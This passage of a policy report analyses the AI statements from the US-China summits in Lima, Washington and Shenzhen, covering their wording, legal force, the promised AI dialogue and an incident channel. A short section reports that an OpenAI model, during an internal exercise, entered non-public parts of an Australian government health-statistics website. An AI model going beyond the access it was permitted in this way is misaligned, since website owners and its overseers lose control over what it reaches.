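Beijing is not known to have publicly confirmed Bessent's account. This does not prove him wrong, since the formal Chinese readout of the Lima meeting was also incomplete. But Beijing followed the Lima readout with a fuller list, and it does not appear to have done so this time.

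#### The White House's account

No White House readout or fact sheet on the Shenzhen talks is known, so the American record of the agreement consists of what the treasury secretary said on television. *ICYMI* (2026), a White House release, lists "Super Intelligence" among the topics in its full heading, but it promotes Trump's Fox News interview and is neither a readout of the meeting nor a list of results.

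#### What probably happened

The mismatch has two plausible explanations. Xi may have repeated his line about human control, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent then described the exchange in military terms. Or the presidents may have discussed military AI directly and Beijing chosen not to publish that part.

The first explanation requires less guesswork. Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington two months earlier, so they were already his position before the Shenzhen talks. The first explanation would also explain why Bessent's wording changed from one sentence to the next, since he may have been recalling a conversation without an agreed text in front of him. But Bessent had worked on the AI channel with Chinese officials in September and may have known of discussions that neither side has made public.

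#### The declaration with Putin

On the same day, Trump and Xi did issue a joint text, together with Russian President Vladimir Putin. Xi chaired their meeting, which was the first time the three countries' heads of state had met face to face, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*. Their "Declaration toward Peace" reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

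AI does not seem to have been among the leaders' points of agreement. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, reduced these to four: reform of the United Nations, more refined fuel, keeping international courts out of their affairs, and a vow about nuclear war. The vow would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima statement, which required human control of nuclear decisions.

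Russian opposition is one possible reason for the statement's absence. The declaration needed Putin's consent, and by Sullivan's account Moscow had opposed such language before. Trump and Xi could still have repeated the statement in a text of their own, but the Chinese readout of their meeting does not mention nuclear weapons, and the White House is not known to have published a readout.

### How the AI items score

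The four questions can be applied to each AI item from the Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen meetings, but the American fact sheet on the Busan meeting contains no AI items to test.

| Item | Did both state it? | Definite act or abstention? | Time or threshold? | Can others observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: start government talks on AI | Not in the American fact sheet | Yes | No | Yes |
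| Washington: next exchange in the Dialogue | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Washington: incident channel | Yes | In part | No | In part |
| Shenzhen: a human involved in major military actions | Only the American side | In part | No | No |
| Shenzhen: AI always under human control | Only the Chinese side | No | No | No |

The promise of a next exchange comes closer to a verifiable commitment than anything else the presidents have announced on AI, including the Lima statement. Both governments published it with a date, and a meeting between delegations is easy to confirm. The main doubt is whether the leaders' own conversation would count as the exchange. But an exchange of views does not limit what either country does with AI, so both governments could keep the promise without changing any model or weapon.

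It is easier to verify that the incident channel has been set up than that it is being used as intended. Each government would know whether the channel existed, since each would be at one end of it. Neither gave a date for setting it up, however, so it could remain an intention for years without either being in breach. Once it was in place, if China did not report an incident, the United States would usually have no way of knowing that one had occurred. If it did find out, the two could still disagree about whether the event counted as an incident.

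Bessent's rule fails mainly because only one government has stated it. If China confirmed it, someone would still have to decide what makes a military action "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved". Even with those terms defined, compliance would be hard to observe. After an attack by autonomous drones, the attacker could always name an officer who had approved it, and the other side could rarely show that the approval was a formality.

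Xi's sentence on human control is broader than Bessent's, covering all AI, civilian and military, but it contains a weaker promise because it states a goal for both countries without committing either to a particular act. Washington could cite it in an argument with Beijing, but it would be hard to identify a Chinese system that clearly violated it.

### Major achievements, or little agreed

The administration's case rests on the Washington and Shenzhen meetings. Trump said in September that the two sides had made "great strides, very positive for both countries". Bessent counted the understanding on military AI among the major achievements of the November trip. He also answered the objection that two countries racing for supremacy in AI will not restrain themselves, saying that the rule about human involvement has "nothing to do with competition" and that both can keep to it while their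 companies compete.

He is right to the extent that a country can train better models and still require an officer to approve an attack. The two are harder to separate in combat, because a person takes time to decide, and an army that always waits for a person's decision may lose to one that doesn't. The rule therefore restricts competition where autonomy offers a military advantage, which is also where each side would most want proof that the other was complying.

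Fudan University in Shanghai also published a favourable commentary, this one on the earlier meeting in Beijing. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. This view gained some support in September, when the two governments announced the Dialogue in matching terms and gave a date for its next exchange.

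Others saw little of substance. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found "few major new deals" in the Beijing results and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, described the Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Renshaw and Hunnicutt wrote that the November trip produced "few tangible victories".

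Most of these verdicts are about the summits as a whole, especially trade and the wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) is more direct, since its analysts thought the Shenzhen meetings were unlikely to change the big disputes, including the one over AI.

Trump's post before the Washington talks, in which he said he wanted to leave AI where it was, is better evidence for the sceptics than any of these judgements. The outcome was consistent with the post. The governments agreed to talk and to open an emergency line, but neither accepted a limit on the technology. The line could help in a crisis even if nobody has defined an incident, provided that someone answers, but it would not help anyone who wanted the two countries to slow down or to rule out a particular weapon.

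George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on something easy "can also build more mutual trust". By that reasoning, the two governments might reach firmer terms on AI once the simpler bargains have held, but those bargains are not yet complete. Reuters expected the leaders to take up the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce at their Miami meeting in December, and did not list AI among the unfinished business for that meeting.

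## What the statements bind in law

International law distinguishes legally binding promises from purely political ones, and a document's name does not determine which kind it contains. None of the AI statements by Biden, Trump and Xi is likely to be legally binding under the tests that courts have used, though the Washington items of September 2026 come closest.

Making a statement legally binding would not make it verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty, but it has no system for checking compliance. Although the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was deliberately non-binding, it called for 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and a neighbouring army could tell whether notice had been given.

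### What makes a text a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whether in one document or several related ones, and "whatever its particular designation". China has joined the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though the State Department accepts much of it as customary law, meaning unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

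So a communiqué or a set of minutes can be a treaty. The difficult part of the definition is "governed by international law", because governments produce many written agreements that they never meant to put under any law. A legal glossary from the UN Environment Programme takes the phrase to mean that the states intended to bind themselves, and lists this intention among a treaty's essential elements. Governments seldom state that intention, so lawyers infer it from the wording and the circumstances.

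Treaty drafters typically write that the parties "shall", "agree to" or "undertake to" do something, and add clauses on when the treaty enters into force and how a party can leave. Drafters who want to avoid a legal duty prefer "should", "intend" or "affirm". The phrase from Lima, "affirmed the need", is at the weak end of this range. No single word is decisive, however, because governments can also "agree" on a view without committing to do anything.

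### Cases that went both ways

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued an unsigned joint communiqué in which they said they had "decided" that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece then sued, relying on that sentence. In its 1978 judgment in the Aegean Sea case, the court said it knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. Whether this one was binding depended on its actual terms and the circumstances in which the two governments drew it up. Their exchanges before and after the Brussels meeting showed that Turkey had expected to go to court only by a further joint agreement. Greece lost, even though "decided" is a stronger verb than any in the Lima paragraph on AI.

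Qatar v. Bahrain had the opposite outcome. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of a meeting in Doha. Under the minutes, Saudi Arabia would continue mediating a territorial dispute until the following May, after which the parties could take it to the ICJ. When Qatar did so, Bahrain's foreign minister objected that he had meant to sign only a statement recording a political understanding. The court held in 1994 that his private intention did not matter, because the minutes did more than summarise a discussion and listed commitments that both sides had accepted. A government can therefore make a treaty without intending to if its minister signs a text containing such commitments.

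In the Nuclear Tests cases, Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. During 1974, the French president, his office and two of his ministers said publicly that France would stop such tests after that summer's series. The ICJ held that these statements bound France, even though there was no agreement and nobody had promised anything in return. It closed the cases because the dispute had disappeared. Critics have objected ever since that the judges treated a policy announcement as a legal promise.

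An ICJ chamber later limited this reasoning in a 1986 judgment on the border between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's finding even if it put the border through Mali's capital. The chamber held that this did not bind Mali, because nothing had stopped the two neighbours from signing an ordinary agreement. The chamber contrasted this with France, which had needed to reassure the whole world and could only do so by a declaration. The United States and China are much more like Mali than France, since their presidents meet several times a year and could sign an agreement on anything they wanted to make binding.

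The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew ten principles from cases like these in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). A public declaration, spoken or written, can create a legal duty if it shows a will to be bound. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can make one, while other officials can do so only within their own fields. The terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope narrows the duty. Under the ninth principle, one state's declaration creates no obligation for another unless the other has clearly accepted it.

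### What China argued about the South China Sea

China has itself argued that political texts can together create a legal duty. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against it over the South China Sea. China refused to take part, but in December 2014 it published a position paper that relied on a 2002 declaration between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and on a series of joint statements with the Philippines. The declaration even contained the word "undertake". China argued that these texts together obliged both countries to settle their disputes by negotiation alone, so the Philippines had no right to go to arbitration.

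The tribunal rejected this argument in its 2015 award on jurisdiction. The declaration "was a political agreement that was not intended to be legally binding", according to the summary from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered the case. The tribunal also held that the other agreements and joint statements did not prevent the Philippines from suing. For a document to be binding, the tribunal required a clear intention to create rights and duties, and it looked for that intention in the document's terms, the circumstances and the parties' later conduct. The evidence included a statement by a Chinese spokesperson, who had described the planned text during the negotiations as a political document and not a legal one.

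China does not accept the award, so the tribunal's reasoning carries little weight in Beijing. But both governments would face a problem if Washington claimed that repeated statements about human control had become a legal duty. China would have to explain why its own 2014 argument did not apply. Washington has called the tribunal's rulings binding, and its claim would probably fail under the tribunal's test.

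### The tests applied

#### Lima

The Lima sentence could meet the requirement of written form, since each government published its own version and the Vienna Convention allows an agreement to consist of several related documents. Its wording is the main obstacle to treating it as binding. The White House readout records that the leaders "affirmed the need" for human control, which expresses a shared view but assigns no task to either country. The circumstances also suggest that the sentence is not binding, since Sullivan announced the result as something to look for in a readout and neither side signed anything. A readout is much closer to a summary of discussions than to the signed minutes from Doha.

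The Nuclear Tests cases offer a slightly stronger argument that the Lima sentence is binding. Both governments published it on behalf of a head of state, and France's declarations in those cases similarly included a communiqué from the president's office. But France named an activity and said when it would stop. The Lima sentence does not define human control, and Biden and Xi could have signed an agreement if they had wanted one.

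#### Washington

The Washington items have the strongest wording. In the White House fact sheet, as quoted by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, the two countries "agreed to establish" the channel, and the next exchange "will occur" by November. The Chinese list has matching terms. A lawyer arguing that the two countries had made a treaty would start with these two related documents, which set out definite acts, and would cite Qatar v. Bahrain.

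The argument would still probably fail. Neither government signed the other's list, and neither is known to have described the items as legally binding. The American document, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is a publicity text about a state visit, and its title would be unusual for a treaty. Even if a court found a duty, it would only require the governments to hold one exchange of views and, at some unspecified time, to open a line of communication.

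#### Shenzhen

The Shenzhen statement has no agreed text, so it falls outside the Vienna Convention, which covers only written agreements. Oral agreements can still be binding. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But the minister had written down what he said, and nobody disputed it. Bessent, by contrast, gave three different versions of the agreement in one interview, and Beijing has not confirmed any of them.

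Bessent's account has a further weakness as a unilateral US declaration, because military operations are not a treasury secretary's field. Trump does have the authority to make one, and he also spoke to reporters that day. According to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, he said he had agreed with Xi to draw up AI safety rules together. If the translation is right, that is an agreement to write rules later, and it contains no rule about human involvement. Neither man's statement could bind China.

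| Test | Lima: human control of the nuclear decision | Washington: talks and incident channel | Shenzhen: humans in military decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement (Vienna Convention) | Two matching texts, unsigned | Two nearly matching texts, unsigned | No text |
| Terms and circumstances (Aegean Sea) | A shared view | Definite acts, but no sign of legal intent | Disputed terms |
| List of commitments (Qatar v. Bahrain) | No | In part | No |
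| Unilateral declaration (Nuclear Tests) | Public, but too vague | Public, but depends on the other side | Too vague, and cannot bind China |
| Likely result | Political commitment | Political commitment | At most an American political claim |

### "Consensus" in Chinese practice

Beijing usually calls what leaders agree on 共识, "consensus" or "common understanding". The Chinese list from Washington, republished in ifeng's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), calls all eight items "outcome consensus". One is the AI Dialogue, another recalls that China and the United States were allies in the Second World War, and in the last the United States welcomes two pandas on loan to the Atlanta zoo. Because the label covers all of these, it cannot by itself show that an item creates a legal duty.

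The Chinese list seems to use a firmer verb for AI than for the leaders' travel plans. In it, the presidents "intend" (有意) to attend the summits that each will host, while the two sides "agree" (同意) to set up the AI talks and the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an English news flash, likewise reports that the two countries "agreed to establish" both, and then calls the result consensus.

The word "consensus" does carry political weight in Beijing, where officials are expected to carry out what leaders have agreed. In July 2026, the foreign ministry said that China was willing to work with the United States to implement the two presidents' "important consensus" on AI, according to the headline of *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识* (Li, 2026). The White House had left the AI talks out of its list of results from Beijing, although it too wrote that Trump had "reached consensus" with Xi "on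 several issues" (White House). By calling the talks a consensus, Beijing could present them as settled and ask Washington to follow through.

Chinese law has a separate procedure for binding agreements. The constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee is not known to have considered any of the AI statements. In Chinese practice, a leaders' consensus therefore looks like a political commitment backed by strong instructions to the bureaucracy. However, the South China Sea case suggests that Beijing might claim a consensus has greater force when that serves its interests.

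### Promises by an earlier president

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents also make executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without that vote. A political commitment needs no Senate vote either, but it is not legally binding, and a new president can abandon it without asking Congress or telling the other government.

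American officials have said before that a joint statement with China was not legally binding. In 1982 the Reagan administration issued a joint communiqué with Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan. Davis Robinson, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that it imposed no obligations under international law and that domestically it was a statement of the policy the president intended to follow. The Obama administration likewise told Congress that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

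Trump has no legal duty to keep to the Lima statement, and his successor will have none to continue the SI Dialogue. The question of whether a new leader is bound by a predecessor's statements has not yet come up in China, where Xi has made all of these statements himself.

### What Congress must be told

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 out of concern that presidents were using executive agreements to avoid the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every binding agreement that was not a treaty. It did not cover political commitments, and later State Department criteria also excluded arrangements that lacked "precision and specificity" (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The Lima sentence would have been exempt on both grounds.

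In 2022 Congress extended the act to what it calls qualifying non-binding instruments. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that the act had never covered non-binding texts before, and called the new duty "only the starting point" because it did not replace consultation. The change took effect in September 2023, two months before Woodside, so the new rules apply to that summit and every one since.

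*Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* explains that an instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of one of the congressional foreign affairs committees requests it in writing. The U.S. Code requires the secretary of state to list every month the instruments that became operative in the previous month and to supply any text that Congress does not already have. The State Department must also publish most of these instruments on its website.

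It is doubtful whether the Lima sentence qualifies. Sullivan presented it as an important first, which suggests a significant impact. But the department's lawyers could reasonably answer that a readout describes a conversation and is not an instrument. That answer would be weaker for the Washington items, which set up a standing dialogue and provide for a new channel. There is no text from Shenzhen to send.

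The State Department is not known to have reported any of these statements to Congress. One committee member in the right position could request them in writing, and the reply would at least show whether the department thinks an instrument exists.

The act also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which would be the most formal document to come out of these summits on a subject close to military AI. If it is non-binding, the Pentagon could probably conclude it without any report under the act.

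### The price of an easy promise

The main argument for non-binding texts is that governments can agree on them when they could not agree on a treaty. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that informal agreements are quicker to make, avoid ratification and attract less scrutiny, and that governments can change them as conditions change. The Lima sentence supports his argument. Sullivan needed about a year to obtain it, even though it has no legal force. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate and a definition of human control that both armies could accept, and negotiators might well have ended with nothing.

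Even a non-binding text can be hard to agree on. The United States had to drop the nuclear passage from its own non-binding Political Declaration to keep signatories. But the United States and China can be more exact when they want to. Their 2025 joint statement on trade at Geneva, which the White House said set "a path for future discussions", contained specific tariff cuts with a date. On AI, they have chosen looser language as well as a looser form.

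The objection is that a government can easily abandon a promise that was easy to make, and may do so without anyone noticing. A country that leaves a treaty normally has to give notice. When the United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, it announced this six months ahead, so the date on which the limits would end was public. If the United States or China changed its mind about the Lima statement, it would owe the other no notice, and its published policy might stay the same.

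The lack of a required withdrawal notice matters little for the Dialogue, because outsiders would see that the meetings had stopped. It matters more for human control of nuclear weapons, where a formal notice would be one of the few possible warnings. But a government that meant to cheat would not give notice under a treaty either, and its rival could not expect much help from a court, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

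The two governments could fix part of this without a treaty by promising to inform each other before changing their policy on human control, much as the Helsinki states promised notice of their military manoeuvres. The promise would still be political rather than legally binding, but a president who dropped the policy would have to either tell the other government first or break a second promise.

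## Whether the promised talks and incident channel came about

None of the AI statements is legally binding, so their value depends on whether the two governments act on them. Promised meetings are the easiest part to check. US and Chinese delegations are known to have held AI talks twice since Woodside, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Both governments promised another exchange for November 2026, but neither is known to have announced that it took place. The incident channel is not known to be working either.

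### Geneva, May 2024

The talks that Biden and Xi had agreed on at Woodside took place six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they did not expect specific results and that US technology controls were not up for negotiation.

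Each government then published its own account. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing also called them constructive, but said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second session.

A second session seemed likely for a while. Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, and the Chinese account of the visit mentioned plans for another round of AI talks at a suitable time and a phone call between the two countries' regional military commanders. The commanders spoke within two weeks, but the AI talks did not resume before Biden left office in January 2025. This did not break a promise, because the Woodside texts had not specified how often the delegations should meet.

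### New York, September 2026

The next known session came 28 months after Geneva. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold new talks, and the two sides held them a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, as planned. On Sunday, 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. The bank JPMorgan had lent them space at its headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close off much of the area, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

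Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc noted that Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other. Its delegation had already complained in Geneva about American restrictions.

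The Chinese account was much shorter. Xinhua's readout, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which adds nothing to the headline. The readout does not mention Bessent's proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). With that qualification, the statement does not contradict the earlier talks in Geneva, where the foreign ministry had been in charge.

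The two governments therefore kept the May agreement, even though the White House had left it out of its fact sheet. However, the AI talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to economic officials, as part of the eighth round of a trade negotiation. This is practical because trade negotiators meet often and can add AI to their agenda, but a dispute over tariffs could now stop the AI talks as well.

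It is less clear whether New York was the first session of the SI Dialogue, which the two governments formally announced only at the end of that week. Both called the November session the "next exchange", which implies that one had already taken place. The Turkish agency Anadolu, in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), instead reported that the first talks would be in November. Unless New York counts, the Dialogue has had no confirmed session.

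### What November was meant to settle

Reports from just after the New York talks differ on the next meeting. Stanciuc wrote that the two sides had agreed to meet again on AI but had set no date, place or format. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November. He may have been describing an American plan that Beijing had not yet accepted. The September announcement set the month of the meeting but not the place.

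The most detailed account of the planned agenda comes from the Chinese side. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. Time had been very short in September, this person said, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, then suggested three areas in which they could make progress:

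- a shared way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents
- a fuller role for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance

Washington is unlikely to welcome the last of these if it leads to international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, The Express Tribune reported.

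In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the Dialogue and that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They also expected to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

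Exchanging testing methods would go further than exchanging views. For example, American testers might describe how they check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and Chinese testers could run a similar check on their own models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought cooperation could begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust might hinder it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Beijing had not listed testing in its public summary of the Dialogue, so an exchange of testing methods was only an American expectation. Even if Chinese officials also expected it, "best practices" does not specify which tests or how much detail either side would share.

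### No record of a November session

EconoTimes reported that on 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the session. Trump and Xi met two days later. The Reuters report on Bessent's subsequent television interview, carried by AsiaOne, covers his claims about military AI, chips and trade, but does not mention a session of the Dialogue or the incident channel.

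In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next exchange only as set for November. Abiri called the September agreement a good first step. He argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had said he expected to raise a similar subject, but Abiri treats it as a topic for the future.

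The deadline passed on 30 November. As of early December there is no known announcement of a session, no named head of either delegation and no published result. There are three possible explanations:

1. The delegations met and neither government publicised it.
2. One or both governments treated the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, or a talk between officials on its margins, as the exchange.
3. The session did not take place.

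An unpublicised meeting would be unusual, because both governments published accounts of the Geneva and New York talks within about a day, and Bessent has been keen to advertise progress on AI. The second explanation fits the evidence best, because Bessent had said in advance that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the Dialogue. It would also have let both governments meet the deadline without the detailed work that the Chinese negotiators had put off until November. But neither government is known to have described the Shenzhen meeting in this way, so the session may have been delayed.

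This is a poor result for the most easily checked promise the presidents have made on AI. The two governments know whether their delegations met, so each can still judge whether the other kept its word. Outsiders cannot judge this without a published readout, because the delegations may have met without announcing it. The governments could have avoided the problem by naming the heads of delegation in September and promising to publish the date of each session.

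### The incident channel on paper

Bessent's proposal in New York had a rough threshold, since it covered incidents that could affect national security. The sentences the two governments published at the end of that week dropped this threshold and refer only to "incidents". On 10 November, Bessent added that either side should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The channel was still a plan then, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

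A week later, EconoTimes found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share no criteria for giving notice and no understanding of how to respond. Either could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

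The Chinese commentary from 玉渊谭天 identified much the same gaps and went further on enforcement. It argued that the arrangement must not remain a verbal promise and that the two sides should agree on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. Public American statements contain nothing about such consequences. If Chinese negotiators hold this view, Beijing may want firmer terms than Washington, although the commentary is not an official position.

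In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. The channel did not exist then, but if it had, the published text would have supported either answer on whether the incident met the threshold for using it. An American official could reasonably decide that this was a matter for OpenAI and Australia. A Chinese official could answer that the channel is meant for cases where a model acts outside its permitted area, since Bessent himself had listed uncontrollable AI agents among the threats the two countries might discuss.

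### No known use

Neither government is known to have said that the channel is open, and nobody has reported a message sent through it. One possible occasion to use it came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before the announcement, and Washington had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, but there is no report that it alerted Beijing.

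This is only weak evidence that the channel does not work. The discovery may not have counted as an incident, because no model had escaped or attacked anything. Intelligence agencies also have good reason to keep such knowledge from a rival. If American officials did send a warning, both governments might prefer to keep it private.

Operators of the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages around the clock, so each side knew every day that somebody was at the other end. The United States and China could do the same and announce it, which would show publicly, before any crisis, that their channel worked. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the related point, in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

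### A hotline that China did not answer

The two countries already have a military hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, which they agreed to set up in February 2008 and first used that spring. It connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry. In 2015 they added an annex on using the line to give notice of a military crisis. On paper, it is much further along than the AI channel:

| | AI incident channel | Defense Telephone Link |
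|---|---|---|
| Agreed | September 2026 | February 2008 |
| Who is at each end | Not announced | The two defence ministries |
| Purpose | Alerts about AI incidents, which nobody has defined | Calls between defence leaders, including in a crisis |
| Duty to reply | None published | None in practice, since China has refused calls |
| In service | Not known | Since 2008 |

China has often not answered the older crisis line when it mattered. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the line, but Beijing refused the call. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation. The previous August, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several sets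 of military talks, and Politico reported that senior Chinese officers were not returning the Pentagon's calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top official for Asia, said in 2021 that when the Americans tried a hotline to China, it rang for hours in an empty room.

The two defence ministers spoke by phone in calmer months, as Austin and Wei did in April 2022, so technical faults do not explain this record. American officials generally see a hotline as a safety device that should be most reliable when relations are worst. Beijing has tended to treat a conversation as a sign of good relations that it can withhold in protest. Chinese officers have also argued that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer to do so.

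The AI channel may be less exposed to this problem when it is used for warnings. If an American model gets out of control, Washington mainly needs to tell Beijing, and a written alert can do that even if nobody there replies at once. But the channel also has to handle questions. If a Chinese model appeared to be attacking American power stations, Washington would want to know within minutes whether the Chinese government was behind it. That would require an official in Beijing with the authority to answer, and the published sentences do not promise one.

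An AI incident is also easier to hide than a collision between warships or a balloon in the sky. A government whose call goes unanswered at least knows that the other side is refusing to talk, but it learns nothing if the other side never sends an alert about an incident.

### The military crisis memorandum

In September the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office led the other. The American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), reports that the two sides agreed on the importance of practical communication measures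 and discussed additional channels, but it does not mention a signing.

China's defence ministry described the same meeting on 13 November, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). It said the two sides had discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation. Neither account mentions a signed memorandum or AI.

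Two days later, the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). According to the newspaper's sources, negotiators were trying to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit, but disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing them. The summit took place, but no signing had been reported by early December.

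This is not a breach, because "as soon as possible" sets no date and the working group met within six weeks of the promise. Both governments could easily announce a signed memorandum, but it would help with AI only if it gave military officers a way to report that an autonomous system had malfunctioned. Neither government has said that the memorandum will do this.

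## What each government has done about human control of weapons

A government can keep a promise about human control of weapons without meeting the other government, so the evidence is in its laws, military doctrine, votes and weapons purchases. A rule that fits the Lima statement may have resulted from it, but may also be older or have another cause. Showing that the statement changed conduct would require a rule or decision that came after November 2024, differed from earlier practice and had no more obvious explanation.

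No public evidence meets that standard for either country. The American rule on nuclear use predates the Lima statement by two years and covers more. China's published policy on keeping weapons under human control also predates the statement and is more general than it. Neither government voted for a UN resolution that quoted the statement.

### The American rule on nuclear use

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States had made a commitment in similar words with Britain and France two months earlier. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, by the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, quotes both commitments and most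 of the later texts.

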